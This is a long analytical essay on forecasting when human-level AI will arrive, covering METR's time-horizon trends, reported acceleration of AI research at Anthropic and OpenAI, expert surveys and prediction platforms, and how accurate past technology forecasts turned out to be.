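More data will distinguish the two views only if supporters of the plateau model say in advance which components it has. Otherwise they can explain any further growth by adding another S-curve. Under the plateau model, the doubling time should lengthen whenever a year or so passes without a major new training method, while under a single exponential it should stay about the same. METR's measured doubling time has shortened since 2023, but so far a new method has arrived each time progress from an earlier one slowed.

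### What AI companies report about their own research

A smooth trend could steepen if AI began to do much of the research that drives it. Forecasters therefore track how much of that research AI does and whether this changes the pace of progress.

Anthropic estimates in its R&D Automation Index that AI leads 26% of the company's research. It used its own Claude models to rate the work, so an error in how they judge AI's role could affect the whole series. The percentage also doesn't measure how much faster the research is going.

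In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks, of the kind that take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. The November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, gives a more detailed picture:

| Task | Agents' success rate without help |
| --- | --- |
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% in March, 46% in October |
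| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% in March, 35% in October |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

An agent that fails at about two-thirds of day-long tasks when working alone can still be a useful intern if somebody corrects it. Whether the claim holds therefore depends on how much direction the definition allows. OpenAI's researchers seem to value the help. When they were asked how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30%. When a separate question asked about staff instead, the median was 40%.

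Naam uses OpenAI's figures to argue that test results greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extending METR's trend with the Epoch index gives about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that the length of real-world tasks agents can handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts.

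Part of that gap comes from how METR measures time. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it times are new to the problem. METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new employee, and someone who knows the project well might be up to ten times faster. The gap also looks smaller if agents are held to a lower success rate, since OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks in October. Naam's finding about growth is more important, if it holds up. With METR's doubling time of 131 days, a constant gap of a factor of 40 would only delay the projected dates by about two years. If the gap is widening, however, the test trend is the wrong one to extend.

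### A twofold acceleration at Anthropic

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a formal test in Anthropic's safety policy for whether AI is speeding up AI research. The test requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic stated in its stock market listing papers in early November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

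Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They found that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports. METR's overall judgement was more cautious. It would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

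The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than the speed of progress. METR was confident that training computing power had not started growing faster, and it attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, about 80% according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, it alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7, somewhat short of double. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. He adds that some of Anthropic's publicly visible gain came from catching up with its rivals.

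Anthropic's doubled pace and the steady Epoch index can both be correct. METR's figure includes three models that Anthropic finished between July and October but had not released, while Epoch's record covers models that outsiders can test. Thezvi accepts that someone looking only at the public models could reasonably argue that the pace has hardly changed. So AI progress could look gradual to the public for months after it had sped up inside a company.

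Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, estimated how much faster the researchers must be working. Progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms. If the two had contributed equally and computing power kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. Her estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty. Better algorithms depend on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If those matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Because ideas get harder to find as research goes faster, she settles on about ten times.

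Anthropic's staff reported an average gain of about 12 times from the company's best internal model, close to Cotra's figure of ten. The agreement is weaker than it looks because the staff figure comes from interviews and informal polls on the company's messaging system, and Cotra's rests on assumed proportions. Cotra believes the threshold has already been passed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) goes less far, finding it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

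Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help other companies go faster. Critics quoted by Mother Jones worry that METR can't do this work without Anthropic's cooperation. METR's finding is still better evidence than Anthropic's own figures, because METR saw the data and was free to reach a different conclusion.

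### Why a capability trend doesn't give a date

To turn the time horizon into a date, a forecaster has to decide what horizon human-level AI would need. Suppose it is one month of work, or about 167 hours. Starting from 16 hours in spring 2026, AI would reach it in early 2027 if the horizon doubles every 89 days, and in early 2028 if it doubles every 196 days. If human-level AI needs a horizon of a full year of work, the dates become late 2027 and about the start of 2030. METR's data can narrow the range of doubling times, but they can't show which horizon human-level AI would need, or whether any horizon in coding would be enough.

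Human-level AI also has to do much more than write software. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in a field is a hundredth of its coding horizon and also doubles every 131 days, it would take about 2.4 years to reach today's coding horizon. A forecast of human-level AI based on the best field could therefore be years too early, even if the forecast for that field was accurate.

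For some kinds of work, forecasters don't yet have a trend to extend. METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement, and Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of them useful. On ARC-AGI-3, AI went from almost nothing to a majority of the available marks in six months, but a forecaster can't tell from a result of zero whether useful test designs are six months or ten years away.

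## Expert surveys and prediction platforms

Capability measurements can't settle what an AI must be able to do to count as human-level, so forecasters must use their judgement. AI Impacts has collected the largest set of such judgements, in four surveys of AI researchers since 2016. In the latest, researchers gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that beat people at every task, by 2042. In the survey fourteen months earlier, the date was 2047.

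AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article from a Hungarian business news site, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The respondents answered in 2024, so the 2042 date does not reflect anything that happened in 2025 or 2026.

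| Survey | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance that every occupation is automatable | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The HLMI date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and hardly changed until it dropped by 13 years in 2023. Some of that drop could come from a change in who took part. The 2022 survey had about 700 participants from two conferences, while AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 from six venues in 2023. The 2024 survey used the same six venues, so the five-year change between 2023 and 2024 is a cleaner comparison.

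### Every task and every occupation

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job. Yet the 2023 survey's forecast dates for these two milestones were 69 years apart. The survey put the question about tasks to 1,714 people and the question about occupations to a different 774, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views.

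One explanation is that the second question is about adoption. Sarma and colleagues read it this way in their RAND review, describing full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) told respondents in both questions to think about feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore jobs where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway.

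The questions did differ in other ways. Before answering the occupation question, respondents had to say when machines could replace particular workers, including truck drivers and surgeons, and name an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That assumption should make its date earlier, but it could explain a gap of decades only if researchers thought a major disruption very likely.

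Some researchers may also think that machines could do each part of a job long before they could do the whole job. This is a reasonable view of current AI agents, which often fail at long tasks even when they can manage each step. But it fits the definition poorly, because combining the parts is also a task.

The surveyors don't know how much each of these factors contributed. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asks whether respondents expect AI that does everything better than people to exist for generations before all jobs are automated, including two generations in which it does the AI research. He suspects they didn't think about the question very hard. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a LessWrong post, similarly argues that full automation of labor should come only slightly later than high-level machine intelligence.

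That seems logically right, but a forecaster still can't tell from it which date to move. Researchers who answered the question about tasks might have given a much later date if they had first considered surgeons. Quoting 2042 without 2098 makes their expectations look more settled than they are.

### From 1,580 answers to one date

The 2042 figure is the year in which the average of curves fitted to each respondent's answers reaches a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), not the date that the middle respondent gave. AI Impacts asks some people for the years by which the chance of HLMI will reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asks others for the chance by certain years, so each person supplies three points. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the researchers fit a gamma distribution, a curve often used for waiting times, to each person's points and then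 average all the curves.

Suppose one person thinks there is a 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2035 and another thinks there is a 10% chance. Averaging their answers gives a 50% chance by 2035, although neither of them believes the chance is even. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a similarly ambiguous result from the 2023 survey, a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. That could mean that most researchers saw a small chance, or that a few were nearly certain.

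People also tend to imply later dates when asked for the probability of an event by a given year than when asked for the year itself. Sarma and colleagues estimate that, within one definition, framing shifts the date by 10 to 15 years, which is two or three times the latest change in the HLMI date. AI Impacts uses both forms in every edition, so the effect should mostly cancel out in comparisons between editions, but it still matters to someone deciding whether to plan for 2042 or 2055.

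Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, treated the task and occupation questions as two attempts to measure the same thing. He got a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Weighting the two questions equally would give at least 25% by 2047, because answers to the task question alone gave 50% by that year. His method of combining individual answers must therefore also have lowered the figure. The 55-year range summarizes what the researchers said better than a single date would.

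### How fast would things change after HLMI?

AI Impacts has also asked researchers directly about suddenness. In the 2022 survey, respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and estimated the chance of two further events.

| Event | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global technological progress becomes dramatically faster, for example tenfold | 20% | 80% |
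| Machines are vastly better than people at all professions | 10% | 60% |

These medians had barely changed since 2016. The typical researcher expected an enormous acceleration eventually but thought it would probably take more than two years. A tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of technological progress into one year, so even 20% is a large probability for something with no precedent. AI Impacts didn't ask about any period between two and thirty years, so someone who expected the acceleration after five years could have given the same answers as someone who expected it after 25.

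Another question partly fills the gap by asking respondents to rate the chance that a version of Good's argument is broadly correct. In this version, AI does nearly all research and development, and the resulting feedback loop could make technology advance more than ten times as fast within five years. A third of respondents thought the argument likely or quite likely, 21% said the chance was about even, and 46% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. Because the argument's wording is "could" rather than "will", respondents could accept it without predicting an explosion.

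Lifland's 30% chance of getting from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year implies much faster progress than these answers do. The survey question starts from machines that can already do everything and allows them two years, yet the median answer was 10%. The endpoints differ, since the survey's includes physical work. The survey also dates from the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, and its respondents weren't chosen for having studied takeoff.

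More recent interviews found researchers divided at the same point. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, who broadly agreed that AI agents would get better at coding, then mathematics, then AI development, and would gradually turn from assistants into autonomous developers. Their predictions about what would happen after that diverged, which is unsurprising because the available measurements also end at roughly this point.

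Seventeen of the 25 thought companies or governments would increasingly keep the most advanced coding and research systems for their own use, which would give the public less warning of any sudden change.

### An expert panel with a stricter definition

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists. It also surveys superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026, the median expert's date for AGI was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

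Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly half of that, or 40%, and it reaches 50% only after 2050. The definition is also demanding, because AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most panellists have to agree that it does.

HLMI also covers physical work, which should make it harder to reach. Yet the researchers AI Impacts surveyed gave a date eight years earlier than the panel's, even though they answered more than a year before the panel did. Either the different respondents or the different wording could explain the gap.

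The panel's answers about METR's time horizon suggest that wording matters here too. When the survey opened, the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. Asked when AI would reach eight hours, the median expert said 2030. Getting from 3.4 to eight hours takes one and a quarter doublings, so the doubling time would have to rise from seven months to more than two years. The experts may expect progress to slow that much, but it seems at least as likely that people think differently when asked for a date than when asked for a level. At METR's rate since 2023, AI would reach eight hours in early 2027. The superforecasters, who said 2028, were closer to this trend.

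Questions that a panel settles by its own vote are easy to misreport. For one such question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first presented as the probability of the scenario. It corrected the wording after criticism, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. A predicted vote share is very different from a probability. If everyone were certain that 23% of panellists would choose "rapid", the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero.

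Looser definitions give much earlier dates. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% said that AGI already exists and another 44% expected it within five years, but 52% said it needs a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% of the sample must be in both the last group and one of the first two, so these researchers either expect the breakthrough within five years or answered inconsistently. With such a small sample, the percentages could easily be off by several points.

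### Metaculus

Anyone can enter a forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, and change it at any time. In late July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed forecast dates of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900).

The weak version requires one system to pass a text-only Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, and to do well on a set of language puzzles and the math section of an American college entrance exam. It must also learn the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore every room of the first level. The strong version requires a longer, more adversarial Turing test, high scores on knowledge and programming tests, and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. Neither version requires the AI to be able to do most people's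 jobs.

Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait on such questions had fallen from about 50 years to about five by 2025. Surveys, platforms and models have all moved to earlier dates, which they regard as a sign that the shift is real. But the forecast date for weakly general AI moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, while the longest horizon measured by METR grew several-fold.

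Forecasters may have become more doubtful about AI. They may also have become more doubtful that anyone will run the required tests, since a company with a very capable model has little reason to stage a Turing test or teach it an old video game. In that case, the forecast date could be later than when AI can meet the criteria.

### Who answers, and what they have all read

The people who choose to answer a survey can differ greatly from the group it is supposed to describe. In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50% on a slightly altered version of the question, asked of people attending a talk on the subject at Harvard before the talk started. The new wording and the two years between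 the surveys may explain some of the difference, but people who came to a talk on AI risk were probably worried already.

Nine out of ten invitations to the AI Impacts surveys went unanswered, so the surveys could have a milder form of this problem. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the 2023 results lean towards alarm. Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about bias from characteristics such as seniority or region, but nobody can check the opinions of people who never replied.

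The AI Impacts survey could also be biased toward later dates. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues it draws on. These staff see unreleased systems, and the heads of their companies expect much faster progress than the median panellist at the Forecasting Research Institute. But they also have a financial and reputational stake in fast progress, so including more of them might not make the forecast dates more accurate.

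A large sample is less valuable than it looks if its members make the same mistakes. If each of n forecasters has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If forecasters' errors were uncorrelated, averaging 1,580 people's forecasts would cut the typical error to about a fortieth of one person's. With a correlation of 0.3, the typical error would still be a little over half of one person's, about the same as averaging three independent forecasters. Nobody can measure the correlation for forecasts of human-level AI yet, because their errors are still unknown. It is unlikely to be small, since AI researchers read the same papers, use the same products and see the same charts.

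Forecasters with the shortest timelines share even more of their premises and evidence. Mother Jones calls the AI safety community a small world and notes that many premises of its forecasts are hotly contested. In November 2026, several prominent members issued far more urgent warnings. The most influential new evidence was METR's report on Anthropic, so their agreement mostly shows how persuasive they found that report.

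Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in its forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. So one expert's stated range, even if honest, leaves out much of the uncertainty a reader should have.

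### A question that resolves once

By contrast, a panel that forecasts next year's battery price learns the actual price every year, and after ten years the organisers have ten forecast errors for each member. If the members' 80% ranges contained the price only five times out of ten, the organisers can widen the next set. They can also give more weight to the members who have done best and correct for a consistent lean towards high prices. Experts on energy costs were overconfident even though they could get such feedback, but other people could measure the overconfidence and allow for it.

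No forecast of human-level AI has yet come true, and most of the surveyed dates are decades away. A researcher who said 2060 in 2022 and 2042 in 2024 has changed his mind without having been shown wrong. If forecasters were using their evidence well, new evidence should move their dates later about as often as earlier, but each AI Impacts survey has given an earlier date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) than the last. This hints that researchers have adjusted too slowly. However, there have been only three revisions, and the sample changed in the largest one, so they are weak evidence for moving the next date earlier before new evidence arrives.

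The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel many questions that resolve within a year or two, so panelists get some of the feedback that people forecasting battery technology get. It is less clear whether this feedback improves their long-range forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later.

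## How past forecasts turned out

Researchers have checked well over a thousand past technology forecasts against later events, and the studies that give an overall success rate put it below half. Few of those forecasts concerned human-level AI, but the results are still useful for judging claims about it because they show which methods have worked and how much a forecaster's record can depend on who grades it.

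### Which methods did best

In work for the US Department of Defense, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) graded about 300 forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. Of the nine attributes they recorded for each forecast, including the kind of technology, only the method and the time span had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts that used quantitative methods were more accurate than those that relied on judgement, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

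A larger share of the events experts predicted eventually happened, but quantitative methods were better at predicting when. This is a problem for forecasting human-level AI, because much of the debate is about timing and speed, and the quantitative record is limited. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too early as too late. Forecasts about computers and robots did better than the rest, though the reason is unclear from the data.

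A larger follow-up in 2012 had broadly similar results. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), researchers extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could verify 1,055. Six of the eight forecasting methods were more accurate than random guessing. But the researchers couldn't build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed, and accuracy seemed to depend partly on chance or on factors they hadn't recorded.

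Forecasts of human-level AI often look decades ahead. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, examined only forecasts of ten years or more, on subjects from population to spaceflight. A forecast generally counted as a success if it missed the actual date by no more than 30% of the time it looked ahead, so an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Of the 435 forecasts Mullins's team verified, 152 (35%) succeeded.

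| Method | Successes | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantitative trends | 38 of 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trends | 15 of 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 10 of 61 | 16% |

Trend-based forecasts clearly did better than expert opinion in the table, but nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report. Some were very strange. The experts predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been around since 1942, and Mullins's researchers assumed they were misreading the forecast. The quantitative forecasts came from three documents, with success rates of 68%, 43% and 20%. That spread is wider than the gap between the best and worst methods in the table, so the choice of documents could explain much of the ranking. The hindcasts of cost trends are better evidence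 for extrapolation, because they used the same method for every technology.

The success rate hardly changed with the time span, at 34% for ten years, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. But long forecasts were less precise than short ones, because the scoring window widens with the time span, from six years for a ten-year forecast to 18 years for a thirty-year one. The steady success rate suggests that errors grew roughly in proportion to the time span.

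Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study for Open Philanthropy, found it hard to learn from. Mullins reported that all the methods beat uninformed guesses, but Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, doesn't find that baseline convincing. A forecaster can score well by predicting only things that are nearly certain, and the old forecasts rarely included probabilities that would show this.

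Many past forecasts were too vague to grade. One forecast from 1964 was that automation would extend to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count. Forecasts of human-level AI today have the same problem.

### Futurists and their graders

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges rate each prediction from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (roughly, "what were they thinking?"). Albright counted predictions with an average rating of 2 or better as accurate. About 45% of all the predictions met that standard, as did about 80% of those in computers and communication. The judges were impressed by the predictions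 of widespread business computing and direct satellite broadcasting, but not by those of human hibernation or mining with nuclear explosives.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, concludes that they were hugely overconfident. He admits that the wording is ambiguous, but Kahn and Wiener also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, with chances of up to about 83%, so they presumably thought everything on the first list was more likely than that.

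Forecasters often measure such errors with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave each of the 100 innovations a 90% chance and saw 45 of them happen would average 0.45, compared with 0.25 for someone who gave each a 50% chance.

The blogger Dan Luu graded the predictions of well-known futurists, whom he took from a Wikipedia list to avoid selecting them by their results. He found 10% of Patrick Dixon's predictions accurate, 7% of Ray Kurzweil's and 3% of Michio Kaku's. Several others had made predictions too vague or too distant to score.

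For contrast, Luu added people he remembered as good predictors, which he admits could bias the comparison. The programmer Steve Yegge was right 50% of the time and the economist Bryan Caplan 100%. Caplan did this mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against other people's rash ones. His perfect score doesn't mean he could predict when a new technology would arrive, because a success rate counts easy and hard questions equally.

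Kurzweil's record depends heavily on who grades it. He has claimed 86% accuracy, which others support by counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as nearly correct. Luu checked the list behind that count and got 7%. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) had volunteers grade the predictions from one of Kurzweil's books, and found the results surprisingly good but Kurzweil's own assessment very inaccurate. A forecaster's success rate therefore means little unless the predictions are precise and someone else grades them.

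Kurzweil, like some who argue for a sudden takeoff, expects progress to feed on itself and keep accelerating. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. Luu points out that it actually rose by about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with no sign of lasting acceleration. This is a good reason to distrust an acceleration that someone has assumed, but a much weaker reason to distrust one that several groups have measured, as they have with AI since 2024.

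Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that Americans who predicted a continuing status quo were about as accurate as those who predicted change, so sceptics can't safely assume that little will change. Specific expertise made no difference to accuracy. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, so a forecaster could be right about when human-level AI will exist and still be wrong about how it will affect the economy.

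Luu found that poor predictors rarely examined their mistakes seriously. In *Predictions Scorecard* (2019), Brooks began regrading all his old predictions every year, which few forecasters do.

### Old predictions of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from the 1950s. Armstrong reduced each prediction to one year, using the midpoint when the predictor gave a range. The most common forecast was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 others (39%).

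They also tested whether predictors expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Among the 55 predictions for which they could estimate a lifespan, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like 15 predictions that had already failed. The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on an error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that their published spreadsheet had no column for whether a predictor was an expert. They had apparently used a column for how the person reached the prediction instead, where 62 entries were labeled "expert authority", matching the number of supposed experts.

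The label "expert" seems to have covered experts who gave no reasons beyond their intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. An AI researcher who used a model could therefore be counted as a non-expert. Kurzweil, Brooks and I. J. Good were each in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error, and Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them.

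| Predictors | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specialists in AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ a good deal, although Armstrong calls the data incredibly sparse. Every group except "others" still favors dates 10 to 25 years away, and people working specifically on AGI favor them most strongly. The corrected data still can't show whether experts are more accurate, because none of the predictions in the database had come true.

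The resemblance to failed predictions doesn't depend on the faulty column, but it is weak evidence because there were only 15 failures, and only fairly short-range predictions could have failed by 2012. Someone writing in 1970, for example, could have been proved wrong by then only if they had predicted AI within 42 years.

The popularity of "about twenty years" is a better reason to doubt forecasts of human-level AI. People who said it in 1965 and people who said it in 1985 can't both have been right, which suggests that many forecasters picked a comfortably distant date rather than working one out. But this doesn't show that human-level AI is still far away, because if it does arrive, forecasts of "twenty years" made two decades earlier will have been right.

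Armstrong and Sotala trust forecasts more when progress depends on steady work, as with Moore's law, than when it depends on a new idea. Many predictors had argued that AI would arrive once computers matched the brain in some respect, such as operations per second. Armstrong and Sotala object that this argument holds only if AI requires no new insight, which the predictors often hadn't shown.

Credentials can also mislead. Armstrong and colleagues think that the forecast in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched AI as a research field, would have seemed the most reliable available at the time, but it was very inaccurate. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who criticised early AI research, turned out to be very prescient.

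### Forecasts of AI test scores

Researchers can check forecasts of AI test scores within a year or two. In August 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt launched a contest to predict the best AI scores on four tests. The forecasters gave probability distributions for 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, so he could check how close their central estimates were and whether the results fell within their ranges. The best-known tests were MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level.

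In the first year, AI improved faster than the forecasters expected on most of the tests, according to *AI forecasting one year in*. The exception was a test of robustness, where AI improved more slowly than expected. Steinhardt (2022) wrote in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* that progress on MATH was "much faster than predicted". Steinhardt's own predictions were worse than the forecasters', and he suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done worse too.

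Four tests on four dates give 16 results, but the results aren't independent. A model that beat expectations in 2022 still counted towards the best score in 2023, so one surprise could make a forecaster wrong several times.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters and AI specialists typically expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 or later. AI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

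Forecasters were more accurate on that year's other tests. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes them as already optimistic about RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, and Epoch AI judged their median forecast basically right. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the median forecast was 60% and the corrected result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

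Open Philanthropy examined AI questions from Metaculus tournaments and found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress. It also found no strong evidence that forecasters did worse on questions looking about two years ahead than on those looking less than a year ahead. Raising every forecast of AI progress by a fixed amount to correct for past underestimates could therefore easily make new forecasts less accurate.

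*AI 2027* erred in the other direction, predicting somewhat faster progress in 2025 than occurred, according to the AI Futures Project's grading of the scenario. A modest shortfall need not change the scenario much. If AI kept advancing at two-thirds of the predicted pace, a milestone two years away in the scenario would take three years.

That grading also provides little evidence about takeoff, because the scenario's jump from superhuman coder to superintelligence isn't due until 2027. The project as a whole is even harder to grade because its forecasts have changed. In December 2025 it moved its date for automated coding several years later, but in its November 2026 update it again called an intelligence explosion in 2027 likely. Changing a forecast in response to evidence is sensible, but a grader has to decide in advance which version to grade.

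### The bet on olympiad gold

Christiano and Yudkowsky found one near-term question on which they clearly disagreed. In late 2021 they estimated the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano looked up past problems and medal thresholds and settled on 8%. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced experimental language models that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. The exact terms leave some room for argument, but Yudkowsky won on any ordinary reading.

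| | Christiano, 8% | Yudkowsky, 16% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brier error with a gold medal | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Brier error without one | 0.006 | 0.026 |

Both forecasters did badly, since a 50% forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.25. Yudkowsky did better because he gave an AI winning gold a 16% chance, twice Christiano's 8%, which earns him log₂(0.16/0.08), or one bit, of credit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. He had less to gain because both of them expected no medal, so observers would have learned little from that outcome.

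One bit of evidence doubles the odds, so someone who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally as forecasters would now give Yudkowsky twice the weight, and someone who had favoured Christiano by nine to one would now favour him by four and a half to one. Christiano at first described the bet in these terms, then conceded that a much smaller update would be reasonable because neither of them had thought very carefully about the question.

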